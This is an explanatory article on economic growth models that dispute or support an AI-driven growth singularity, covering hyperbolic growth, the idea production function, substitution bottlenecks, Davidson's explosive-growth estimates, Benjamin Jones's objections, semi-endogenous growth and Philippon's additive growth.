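# Economic growth models that dispute an AI growth singularity, and what they predict

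## What exponential, hyperbolic and explosive growth mean

The economic version of the singularity hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence (AI) will create a feedback loop in which AI raises output, part of that output funds more and better AI, and growth speeds up with every round. In the simplest mathematical versions, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Many economists and AI researchers dispute this, using growth models that change some of the assumptions behind the loop. They don't all expect slow growth. Their forecasts range from a slight rise in productivity to a world economy that doubles every few years.

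The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). At that pace it doubles every 20 to 30 years.

### Constant and rising growth rates

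An economy grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same whatever its size. Write Y for output, g for the growth rate and dY/dt for the speed at which output rises:

dY/dt = gY

An economy growing exponentially adds more each year, since 3% of a big economy is more than 3% of a small one, but its doubling time never changes. At 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years. In growth theory this is the steady case, which most textbook models are built to reproduce, although people often say "exponential" when they mean "explosive".

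Hyperbolic growth is different because the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Here a is a positive constant and B measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is a, and growth is again exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy expands.

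For any B above 0, however small, output reaches infinity at a finite date. The proof is short. Instead of Y, follow the quantity Y^(−B), which shrinks as Y grows. Its rate of change works out to −aB, a constant, so it falls in a straight line and hits zero after a finite time. When Y^(−B) is zero, Y is infinite. The waiting time from today is today's value of Y^(−B) divided by aB, and since today's growth rate is aY^B, that comes to

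time to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a version of this equation with random shocks to estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE, and put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With growth of 3% a year, the formula gives 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes 19 years, and each later doubling takes 68% as long as the last: 13 years, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

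| Years from now | Growth rate on the hyperbolic path | Output on the hyperbolic path (today = 1) | Output with steady 3% growth (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 5.9% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 17% | 24 | 4.5 |
| 54.5 | 30% | 66 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 300% | about 4,300 | 6.0 |
| 61 | infinite | infinite | 6.2 |

Steady growth over the same 61 years multiplies output about sixfold. After thirty years the hyperbolic economy is only 40% larger than the exponential one, and nearly all of the divergence comes in the last decade. The date of the singularity is also sensitive to B. It is 74 years away if B is 0.45, two standard errors below Roodman's estimate, and 51 years away if B is 0.65, two standard errors above it.

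Growth can accelerate without being hyperbolic, though. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives examples such as dA/dt = A log(A), where the growth rate rises without limit but A stays finite at every date.

### Why doubling every input can more than double output

So far B is just a number that fits a curve. The way economists model production helps explain why growth might rise with size. In their models, output comes from combining labour (workers), capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and technology, which here means knowledge of how to use the other two.

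Capital alone cannot keep growth going, because it has diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of handing a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. The first billion raises output, the second raises it somewhat less, and by the time the world has ten billion, another billion makes little difference because nobody is free to use them. Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, still the standard starting point, has this property. Its economy keeps growing only because labour and technology rise at rates Solow set from outside the model. Inputs like these are called exogenous, while inputs whose growth the model itself explains are called endogenous.

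Technology differs from laptops because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Jones (2019) illustrates this with a computer factory in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. A company can double its production by building an identical factory across the street, with equivalent workers and the same machines and materials. It does not have to invent the computer again, because both factories can use the same design. Since doubling the physical inputs doubles output, doubling them and also improving the design must more than double it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

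A common production function is Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is a share between 0 and 1, and A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. Doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A as well quadruples it.

Now let the economy reinvest. In an example from Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a companion essay to his paper, an economy starts with one unit of every input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input, technology included. Every input has doubled, so output is 4. Four times the output pays for four times the reinvestment, which takes each input from 2 units to 6. That is a tripling, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Carry the arithmetic one generation further and output multiplies by 49. The growth rate climbs although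 nobody has become thriftier or cleverer. (Ideas come at a constant price in this example, which is generous.)

The kind of growth a model produces depends on how each input responds to output. Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can raise its stock. Machines are accumulable, but human labour today mostly is not. Davidson (2021) recounts in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that richer societies since the late nineteenth century have not turned extra output into extra people. AI that could do a worker's job would change that, because firms could then buy more labour the way they buy machines. This is the main reason growth theorists are interested in AI.

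### The idea production function

Knowledge also has to come from somewhere. The equation that most of the models share is due to Charles Jones, the author of the review of Romer, who proposed it in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the flow of new knowledge. On the right, L is now the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The type of growth depends on the two exponents.

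The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. When more researchers work at the same time, some pursue the same discoveries, and they all spend more time coordinating. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

β stands for ideas getting harder to find. Divide the equation by A and the growth rate of knowledge is δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises whenever β is above 0. Suppose β is 1. Then each doubling of knowledge halves the growth rate that a research force of fixed size can deliver. To hold the rate steady, the world needs twice as many researchers after each doubling if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than an exponential, and no singularity is in sight.

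The picture changes once AI does the research. Ord works through a version, which several recent papers use, in which A measures the efficiency of AI software. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by A, since software twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

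With C held fixed, this is the hyperbolic equation with λ − β in place of B. Software efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if λ exceeds β, grows exponentially if they are equal, and its growth rate falls if λ is smaller. Researchers often express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the loop accelerates without extra chips if r is above 1. (Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point.) Whether r is above or below 1 is an empirical question, and the estimates disagree.

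### Substitution between tasks

Both equations treat research or production as a single uniform activity. Real work consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up some of them enormously and others not at all. The effect on total output then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which firms raise its use relative to the other.

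A hypothetical drug company has two tasks, designing compounds and testing them in patients, which matter equally at the start. AI then multiplies the number of designs by 100, while the number of tests stays the same. If designs and tests were perfect substitutes, output would rise about fiftyfold. With σ at 2 it rises thirtyfold, and with σ at 1 tenfold. With σ at 0.5 it rises by a factor of 1.98, and even an infinite number of designs would only double it. With σ at 0 the company needs one test for every design, so output does not rise at all.

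These figures come from economists' usual formula for such cases, Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two tasks and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The dividing line is σ = 1, where the formula is undefined but its limit is the square root of X₁ times X₂. Below 1, the task that AI doesn't improve is a weak link, which puts a ceiling on output however fast the other task improves. The ceiling is higher when the slow task has less weight. If testing had a weight of one tenth instead of one half, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be a factor of 10.

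The same reasoning applies inside AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, data and several kinds of computing power as inputs that could hold back AI progress if they strongly complement AI capabilities. A feedback loop can therefore pass the test for acceleration today and fail it later, as the scarce input begins to limit progress.

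### A singularity, explosive growth and an intelligence explosion

Three different claims tend to travel together in this debate, and a model can support one of them and contradict another.

A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is the finite date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite; proponents think the curve may fit well for a long time and then fail before that date. Roodman similarly takes the infinities in his own model as a sign that it loses accuracy beyond a certain range and that something it omits must take over. Economists were uneasy about such curves long before anyone applied them to AI. Solow once joked that exceeding any bound "before Christmas" is quite different from exceeding it eventually.

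Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of at least 30% a year, ten times the recent rate, which would double output every two to three years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. An economy that grew by 35% every year for a century would meet both definitions, but its growth would be exponential and its output would never become infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how such growth could occur with no technological progress and constant returns to scale, if AI workers are cheap enough to build that investment multiplies them very quickly.

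The intelligence explosion concerns the abilities of machines, not the size of the economy. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's statement doesn't give a growth rate for the economy or a date at which anything becomes infinite.

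Later writers have blurred this distinction. Cunningham and colleagues complain that people often conflate the terms. They define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is much stronger than what Good wrote. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "singularity" for the end state and "intelligence explosion" for the process leading to it.

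If a model's GWP has a singularity, growth in that model must pass 30% beforehand, as it does in the table above about six years before the singularity. But growth can pass 30% without leading to a singularity. A singularity in software efficiency also does not guarantee one in GWP, because construction, clinical trials or regulation may hold back growth. Explosive growth does not require machines smarter than people, because a very large number of AI workers of ordinary human ability might be enough.

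Good's "unquestionably" is hard to defend. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input becomes a bottleneck. In the notation above, the first objection concerns the size of β relative to λ, and the second concerns σ. Good's argument establishes that a better designer can build a better machine, but not how much better each machine is than the last or how long each one takes to build.

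## The case for a growth singularity

The case for a singularity rests mostly on economic history. Over thousands of years, the world economy has tended to grow faster as it became larger, and growth theory describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. Proponents argue that the mechanism stopped working in the late nineteenth century and that AI could restart it.

### Population and ideas

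Michael Kremer set out the mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). For most of history people lived close to subsistence. A better way of growing wheat didn't make a village richer for long, because the extra food fed extra children until income per head fell back to its old level. But the larger population included more people who might think of the next improvement.

In the simplest version, land is fixed, so output is Y = A P^α, where P is population, A is technology and α is below 1. Income per head, Y/P, always returns to the subsistence level, so population must rise by 1/(1−α) per cent whenever technology rises by 1%. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, the growth rates of both technology and population are proportional to P. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

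In 1960, before Kremer's work, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus. It reached infinity in 2026. Roodman thinks they were not entirely serious, since they chose Friday 13 November as the date. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Kremer also ran a test that did not depend on curve fitting, comparing five regions that had developed in isolation from each other. If more people means more ideas, the regions with the most people at the start should have ended up with the best technology. Davidson reports that the regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. However, five regions is a very small sample, and the more populous ones may have had other advantages,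 such as more land or more kinds of crops.

### Roodman's model

Kremer worked with population. Roodman's model, whose fitted B of 0.55 produced the hyperbolic path in the table above, uses GWP instead, and it adds chance. The equation in his technical paper amounts to

dY = (aY^(1+B) + bY) dt + cY^(1+B/2) dW

The first term is the earlier hyperbolic equation. The second, bY, allows for a steady rate of growth or decay. In the last term, dW is a random shock that averages zero, and c sets the size of the shocks. The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows. The equation doesn't require B to be positive. If past growth had looked exponential, the fitted B would have been near zero.

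The data begin in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. They end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are rough, but Roodman points out that output is easier to estimate when nearly everyone lives at subsistence, because the task is then mostly counting people.

Roodman then ran 10,000 simulated histories from each end of the data. Starting in 10,000 BCE, the median history reaches infinity in 1527, and some histories take off thousands of years earlier or later. Starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Under the fitted model, the probability that the economy never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation has the right form, as he acknowledges, so it is a poor guide to how confident anyone should be. Davidson used the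 same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% a year. The median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

These dates don't fit the economy's actual growth rate. With B at 0.55 and growth of 3%, the formula in the previous section predicts infinite output in 61 years, which from 2019 means 2080. To get there by 2047, the economy would already have to be growing by about 6.5% a year, so the fitted curve has the modern economy growing about twice as fast as it does. This estimate is rough because the formula leaves out bY and the shocks.

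Roodman found the same weakness with a different test. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the model to the earlier data only and checked where actual output fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and the four values since 1990 were all low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model would usually predict, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

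He also cautions that his equation lets growth feed back on itself instantly, whereas innovations take time to spread. He notes that such lags are enough to prevent an infinity, though output could still become enormous. In a second model, he let the economy use up natural resources as it grew, and output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, but he is much less sure which way it will go.

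### Why growth stopped accelerating

Roodman's equation doesn't include population, so it can't explain why recent growth has fallen short of the curve. Davidson favours the demographic transition as the explanation. From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose. Until then, new ideas had raised output, higher output had raised population, and more people had produced more ideas. Afterwards, new ideas raised incomes without raising population, so labour was no longer accumulable in the sense used in the previous section.

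If this is right, slow growth since 1900 is not evidence against the feedback loop. The loop works only if population responds to output, and growth stopped accelerating soon after population stopped responding. Ideas may also have become much harder to find over the same period, but Davidson concluded that the demographic transition mattered more. In several growth models, output would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with research becoming as difficult as it did. The demographic transition would have ended the acceleration in these models even if research had stayed much easier. The argument rests on models, and Davidson remains uncertain about it.

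Most papers on very long-run growth explain the earlier period by a single structural change around the industrial revolution, not by a feedback loop that accelerated over millennia. The percentiles Roodman found for the nineteenth century fit that explanation better than his own. Davidson thinks both processes played a part.

In this argument, AI replaces the missing people. If robots could do any task a human worker can, and at lower cost, as Davidson imagines, more output would again lead to more workers, as it did before 1880. The workforce would also grow faster, because robots don't need twenty years of upbringing and education.

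Growth can accelerate even in Solow's model, where technology improves at a rate fixed from outside, if machines can do all the work. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so capital no longer has diminishing returns. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines, including AI workers, produces 40 cents of output a year, and society reinvests a quarter of output. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines and the economy both grow by 10% a year. If technology also raises output per machine by 1% a year, the growth rate rises to 10.1% after one year and passes 30% after about 110 years. Output never becomes infinite in this example. For a singularity, the machines would also have to speed up technological progress.

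Trammell and Korinek conclude in a literature review, revised in 2025, that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. They argue that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. The economic argument therefore depends less than I. J. Good's did on highly intelligent machines, and more on machines that can build and operate other machines.

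### Three accounts and their odds

Davidson sorts forecasts of growth into three accounts, which he calls stories.

| Account | Evidence behind it | Forecast to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive | GWP since 10,000 BCE, which has grown at a rising rate | Growth reaches 30% a year |
| Standard | Income per head in the richest countries, which has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years | Growth stays near its recent rate, slows down, or rises to perhaps 4% |
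| Ignorance | Both trends, without enough trust in any theory to choose between them | Explosive growth is possible, but nobody should confidently expect it |

A simple extrapolation supports the explosive account. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so a further rise to 30% might take decades. The standard account is supported by better data and most experts. In a survey that Davidson cites, every respondent was 90% sure that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. He notes that the organisers showed the respondents only twentieth-century figures and didn't ask them about explosive growth.

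He departed from the standard account in one respect, for theoretical reasons. He found it strikingly hard to build a model in which growth stays exponential forever, because most such models need some parameter to take exactly one value. With a slightly different value, growth either goes to infinity or dies away. He came to think it more likely that the steady growth since 1900 is a temporary phase. Explosive growth could follow, but so could stagnation, since the number of researchers cannot keep rising as it has if populations stop growing.

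In 2021, Davidson, who made the best-known economic case for explosive growth, thought stagnation was more likely. He gave explosive growth by 2100 a probability of at least 10%, with a central estimate of about 25%. The 10% figure combines a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one third that it then leads to explosive growth. He gave stagnation, in which the world economy doubles only about every 50 years by the end of the century, a probability of at least 25%, with a central estimate of about 40%. He described both central estimates as unstable.

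### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the idea production function), thought even 10% was too high, or at least considered 30% growth "very unlikely". In a review of the report, he objected first to the extrapolation. The claim that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, relies on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows well. If the starting rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Growth has risen by about three percentage points in the past, but never by the 27 needed to go from 3% to 30%.

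Davidson conceded that the ratio was fragile and said he would rely on it less. He also imagined an economist in 1600 who used the same reasoning. Because growth had only ever risen by a fraction of a percentage point, this economist would have wrongly ruled out 3% growth. The example is a fair answer to someone who wants to dismiss 30% growth without examining the mechanism, but it gives no positive reason to expect growth that fast.

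Jones then pointed out that growth of 30% a year, sustained for 25 years, would make people roughly a thousand times richer. American income per head today is only about a hundred times what a person needs to avoid starving. The technology behind such growth would also need new equipment and infrastructure, and the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained to use it would resist the change.

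Davidson suggested an easier path to rapid growth, in which AI raises everyone to a standard of living that some people already have. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million. If AI let everyone consume that much within 18 years, world output would grow by 30% a year. Jones was not persuaded, because poor countries mostly fail to use technologies that already exist. Economists attribute this to problems such as corruption, conflict and insecure property rights, and it isn't clear how AI would solve them.

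Jones and Davidson disagreed about what would happen if AI made half the tasks in the economy infinitely productive and did nothing for the other half. Jones calculated that income per head would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of substitution (σ) of two thirds, found that output would quadruple. The previous section's formula for two equally weighted tasks gives Davidson's result at that σ and Jones's at a σ of about 0.37. A fairly small disagreement about how well tasks substitute for each other thus leads to a large one about what AI can do for growth, and neither man had a direct measurement of σ for an economy run by AI.

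Jones and Davidson ended closer to agreement than they began. Jones conceded that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, perhaps a decade, than as a sustained rate, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.

### Feedback between fields of research

Both the 2021 report and the review treat technology as a single quantity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors that help each other. For example, better chips make software experiments cheaper to run, and better software can help design chips. The paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated, is the most developed version of the case for a singularity. It starts from a semi-endogenous model, which assumes that ideas get harder to find.

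Automation strengthens two feedback loops in this model. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research more productive in the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. If the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, growth becomes explosive, which in this paper means faster than exponential.

A sketch with a single sector, much simpler than their network, shows how the loops combine. Let K be the number of AI-driven machines and A their efficiency. Machines have a weight f in research and a weight s in production, and people, whose number is fixed, do the rest. When efficiency rises by 1%, every machine already doing research becomes 1% more effective. Machines in production improve too, so output rises, and reinvestment adds to the stock of machines. With the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which σ is 1,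 the stock eventually rises by s/(1−s) per cent. The effective quantity of machine labour, A times K, has then risen by 1/(1−s) per cent. Growth accelerates if

r × f / (1 − s) > 1

where r is the returns to research. If machines do all the research and none of the production, f is 1 and s is 0, and this is the familiar test of whether r exceeds 1. But suppose that machines have a weight of 0.4 in production. The test is now whether r exceeds 0.6. A research loop too weak to sustain itself can succeed with the economy's help. On the other hand, if machines do only half the research, r must exceed 1.2.

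Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives separate odds for three feedback loops in AI development. The research group puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments. They also draw on mathematical work by the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, so they aren't independent support for it.

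Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation doesn't predict when software research will be automated. Nor is the six-year figure a forecast for GWP, since it only describes how long the model's equations take to reach infinity.

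The single-sector sketch depends on σ being 1. With Cobb-Douglas production, the weights f and s stay the same however many machines there are, so machine labour keeps its power to raise output even when it is abundant. If σ is below 1, the tasks that still need people gain weight as machine labour becomes plentiful. Both f and s then shrink, and growth may stop accelerating. Davidson and colleagues report in their abstract that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. In the sketch, automation would have to raise f and s as quickly as scarcity lowers them. Whether it will depends on AI and the remaining tasks, and has to be established outside the growth model.

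### The argument step by step

The case for a growth singularity has five steps. A singularity in GWP needs all five, but cheap AI labour and investment might be enough for explosive growth.

1. **AI makes labour accumulable.** Firms and laboratories can turn output into more workers by building machines. Economists who forecast small gains from AI dispute this for the near future, since they expect AI to take over only a modest share of tasks.

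2. **The remaining tasks do not hold output back.** Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones deny this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which they first circulated in 2017. In their model, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and such tasks can prevent an explosion even when AI automates much of the production of ideas. A later model by Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to separate fields of research. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

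3. **Research effort outruns the growing difficulty of ideas.** In semi-endogenous models with human researchers it does not, and growth slows when the number of researchers stops rising. AI researchers might change this, but Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a further difficulty. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. That requires research to divide into ever more useful tasks that people or machines can do at the same time. The paper disputes this, although it still concludes that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

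4. **Each round of feedback keeps getting faster.** Ord disputes this step. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, the time one round of AI improving AI takes, rapidly approaches zero. If every round needs at least a month to train a model or a year to build a factory, growth can still accelerate, but without a singularity.

5. **Adoption keeps pace.** Businesses and governments must put new technology to use about as fast as AI produces it. Economists who stress slow adoption deny this, and so did Benjamin Jones when he pointed to obsolete equipment and political resistance. Davidson replies that a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough, because the rewards for doing so would be huge. That country would still have to build the power stations and factories.

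## Steady growth limited by the number of researchers

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, making Americans roughly 20 times richer. Economists use the US to represent the technological frontier because poorer countries can grow faster for a while by adopting technology that richer ones already have. Davidson, whose standard account rests on this record, saw no sign of growth speeding up and some sign of it slowing. Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls the 2% rate "surprisingly stable". It is surprising because the number of researchers rose many times over while growth stayed the same.

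### Why more researchers have not meant faster growth

Most growth economists explain this with the idea production function, in which the growth rate of knowledge is

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

For g to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = (λ/β) × n = r × n

Long-run growth is therefore proportional to growth in the number of researchers, and r is again the returns to research. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because it explains the research that produces growth but takes n, on which the long-run growth rate depends, as given.

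The economy also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If a run of good discoveries pushes growth above rn, A^β rises faster than L^λ, further discoveries become harder, and growth falls back. If a government permanently doubles the number of researchers, growth speeds up for a time and then returns to the same long-run rate, but income stays permanently higher than it would have been.

*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) applies this equation to US data. Research effort grew by 4.2% a year and the stock of ideas by 1.61%, so r is 1.61 / 4.2, or 0.38.

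Earlier models, such as Paul Romer's from 1990, have no β, which makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Growing at 4.2% a year, that number doubles about every 17 years, so growth of 2% should have risen to 4%, then 8%, and reached 32% in less than 70 years. Growth did not accelerate this way, and the simplest way to fix the models is to add a positive β.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who use the same theory to argue that explosive growth is possible, find that it fits other evidence too. It implies that long-run frontier growth should be of the same order as the fastest population growth, a few per cent a year, which is roughly what happened. They also cite studies in which it fits recent data on productivity and research effort better than rival theories do.

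### Measuring research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Bloom and his co-authors start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort, and statistics exist for both. If a laboratory needs twice as many people to keep something improving by 5% a year, its research productivity has halved.

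The most famous case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip roughly every two years. The doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the pace of doubling hardly changed, research productivity fell to about one eighteenth of its old level. The paper found falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms it examined.

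The whole American economy shows the same pattern. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity* (2020) reports that the number of researchers grew several-fold while productivity growth rose and fell by small amounts. Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of about 0.32 for US total factor productivity (TFP) from Bloom and colleagues, close to the 0.38 above. At that value, each doubling of productivity makes further progress so much harder that keeping growth at the same rate takes nearly nine times as many researchers.

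### What happens when the population stops growing

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people go into research. That share cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run n equals the population growth rate. If r is about a third and the population grows by 1% a year, productivity grows by about a third of a per cent a year.

This is far below the growth Americans are used to. Charles Jones argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years because education rose, the economy made better use of people's talents, and research took up a growing share of the workforce. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes an estimate that temporary forces like these account for 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth since the 1950s. The theory explains why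 growth did not rise with research effort, but a slight weakness is that it doesn't explain why so many temporary forces added up to such a steady 2%.

The population may not even keep growing. Holding it steady takes slightly more than two children per woman. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) cites United Nations figures that put the rate at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. He therefore asks what the standard models imply if the population shrinks.

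The table below shows this calculation, using the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3, one of the pairs of values he takes from Bloom and colleagues. Productivity growth starts at 1% a year in every row.

| Number of researchers | Productivity growth after 100 years | Productivity after 100 years (today = 1) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 3% a year | 1% | 2.7 | Steady growth of 1% |
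| Rises 1% a year | 0.44% | 1.8 | Steady growth of 0.33% |
| Stays constant | 0.25% | 1.6 | Growth fades towards zero, but productivity has no ceiling |
| Falls 1% a year | 0.13% | 1.4 | Productivity approaches a ceiling of 1.6 |

Living standards eventually rise much higher with a constant population than with a shrinking one. A fixed number of researchers keeps adding ideas forever, though each new idea adds proportionally less to what people already know. If the number of researchers shrinks towards zero, they will only ever have a finite number of ideas. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards level off while the population dwindles. If the population falls by 1% a year, he calculates that income per person would end up only 60% to 90% higher than today. Even in the older model without β, the gain is 170%. GWP would eventually shrink, because fewer and fewer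 people would be earning an income that had stopped rising.

Jones offers this as a possibility, not a forecast. Groups with many children could come to make up more of the population, and governments could encourage larger families. But he also finds that if a society lets its population shrink for long enough, even the best policy from then on may not bring growth back.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

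In *Additive Growth*, Thomas Philippon (2022) argues that TFP grows by a constant amount each year, not by a steady percentage as the semi-endogenous model and its rivals assume. With US productivity set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% growth at first. After about 40 years productivity had doubled, so the same increase was half as large in percentage terms, and by 2019 it was about 0.9%. This corresponds to a B of −1 in the hyperbolic equation, so the growth rate falls as productivity rises, the opposite of what happens in an accelerating economy.

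To test the idea, Philippon imagined two forecasters in 1983 who knew US productivity since 1947. One fits a straight line to the data and the other an exponential curve, and each predicts productivity from 1984 to 2019. The two fit about equally well before 1983, but afterwards the straight line stays close to actual productivity while the exponential ends up far above it. On this reading, what economists call the productivity slowdown reflects a mistaken expectation of exponential growth. Philippon repeated the comparison with ten-year forecasts for 23 countries since 1890. The additive (straight-line) model did better in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger on average.

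Under additive growth, output per hour rises by a larger amount each year because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, but its growth rate still falls towards zero. With the population held constant, Philippon's additive model predicts that output will rise by 59% from 2020 to 2060, while the exponential model predicts that it will double.

In a thought experiment about electricity, Philippon also asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. American output today would be about twice as high if growth is exponential, because the head start compounds, but about 15% higher if growth is additive. He finds the doubling wildly implausible. Exponential growth is a strong claim because it requires each discovery to keep making later discoveries easier without end.

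The most detailed reply is *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It argues that Philippon's forecast errors do not show how strongly the data favour one model over the other, and calculates this for US productivity since 1954. The observed data were about 50 times more probable under the additive model, but nearly all of this advantage came from how the models treat volatility. Productivity growth has become less volatile since the 1950s, and an additive model reproduces this automatically because shocks of a constant size become smaller percentages of a larger total. When volatility was allowed to change over time in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would move someone who began with even odds only to 61% in favour of additive growth.

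The longer record also gives Philippon's model less support. To fit British history, the model needs the yearly increment to jump around 1650, 1830 and 1930. When the forum author gave an exponential model the same number of jumps, it fitted British data since the 1200s better, by a factor of 3,742. The author doubted so large a number and suspected a problem with the fitting procedure, so the result is best read as a sign that the old data do not favour linear growth.

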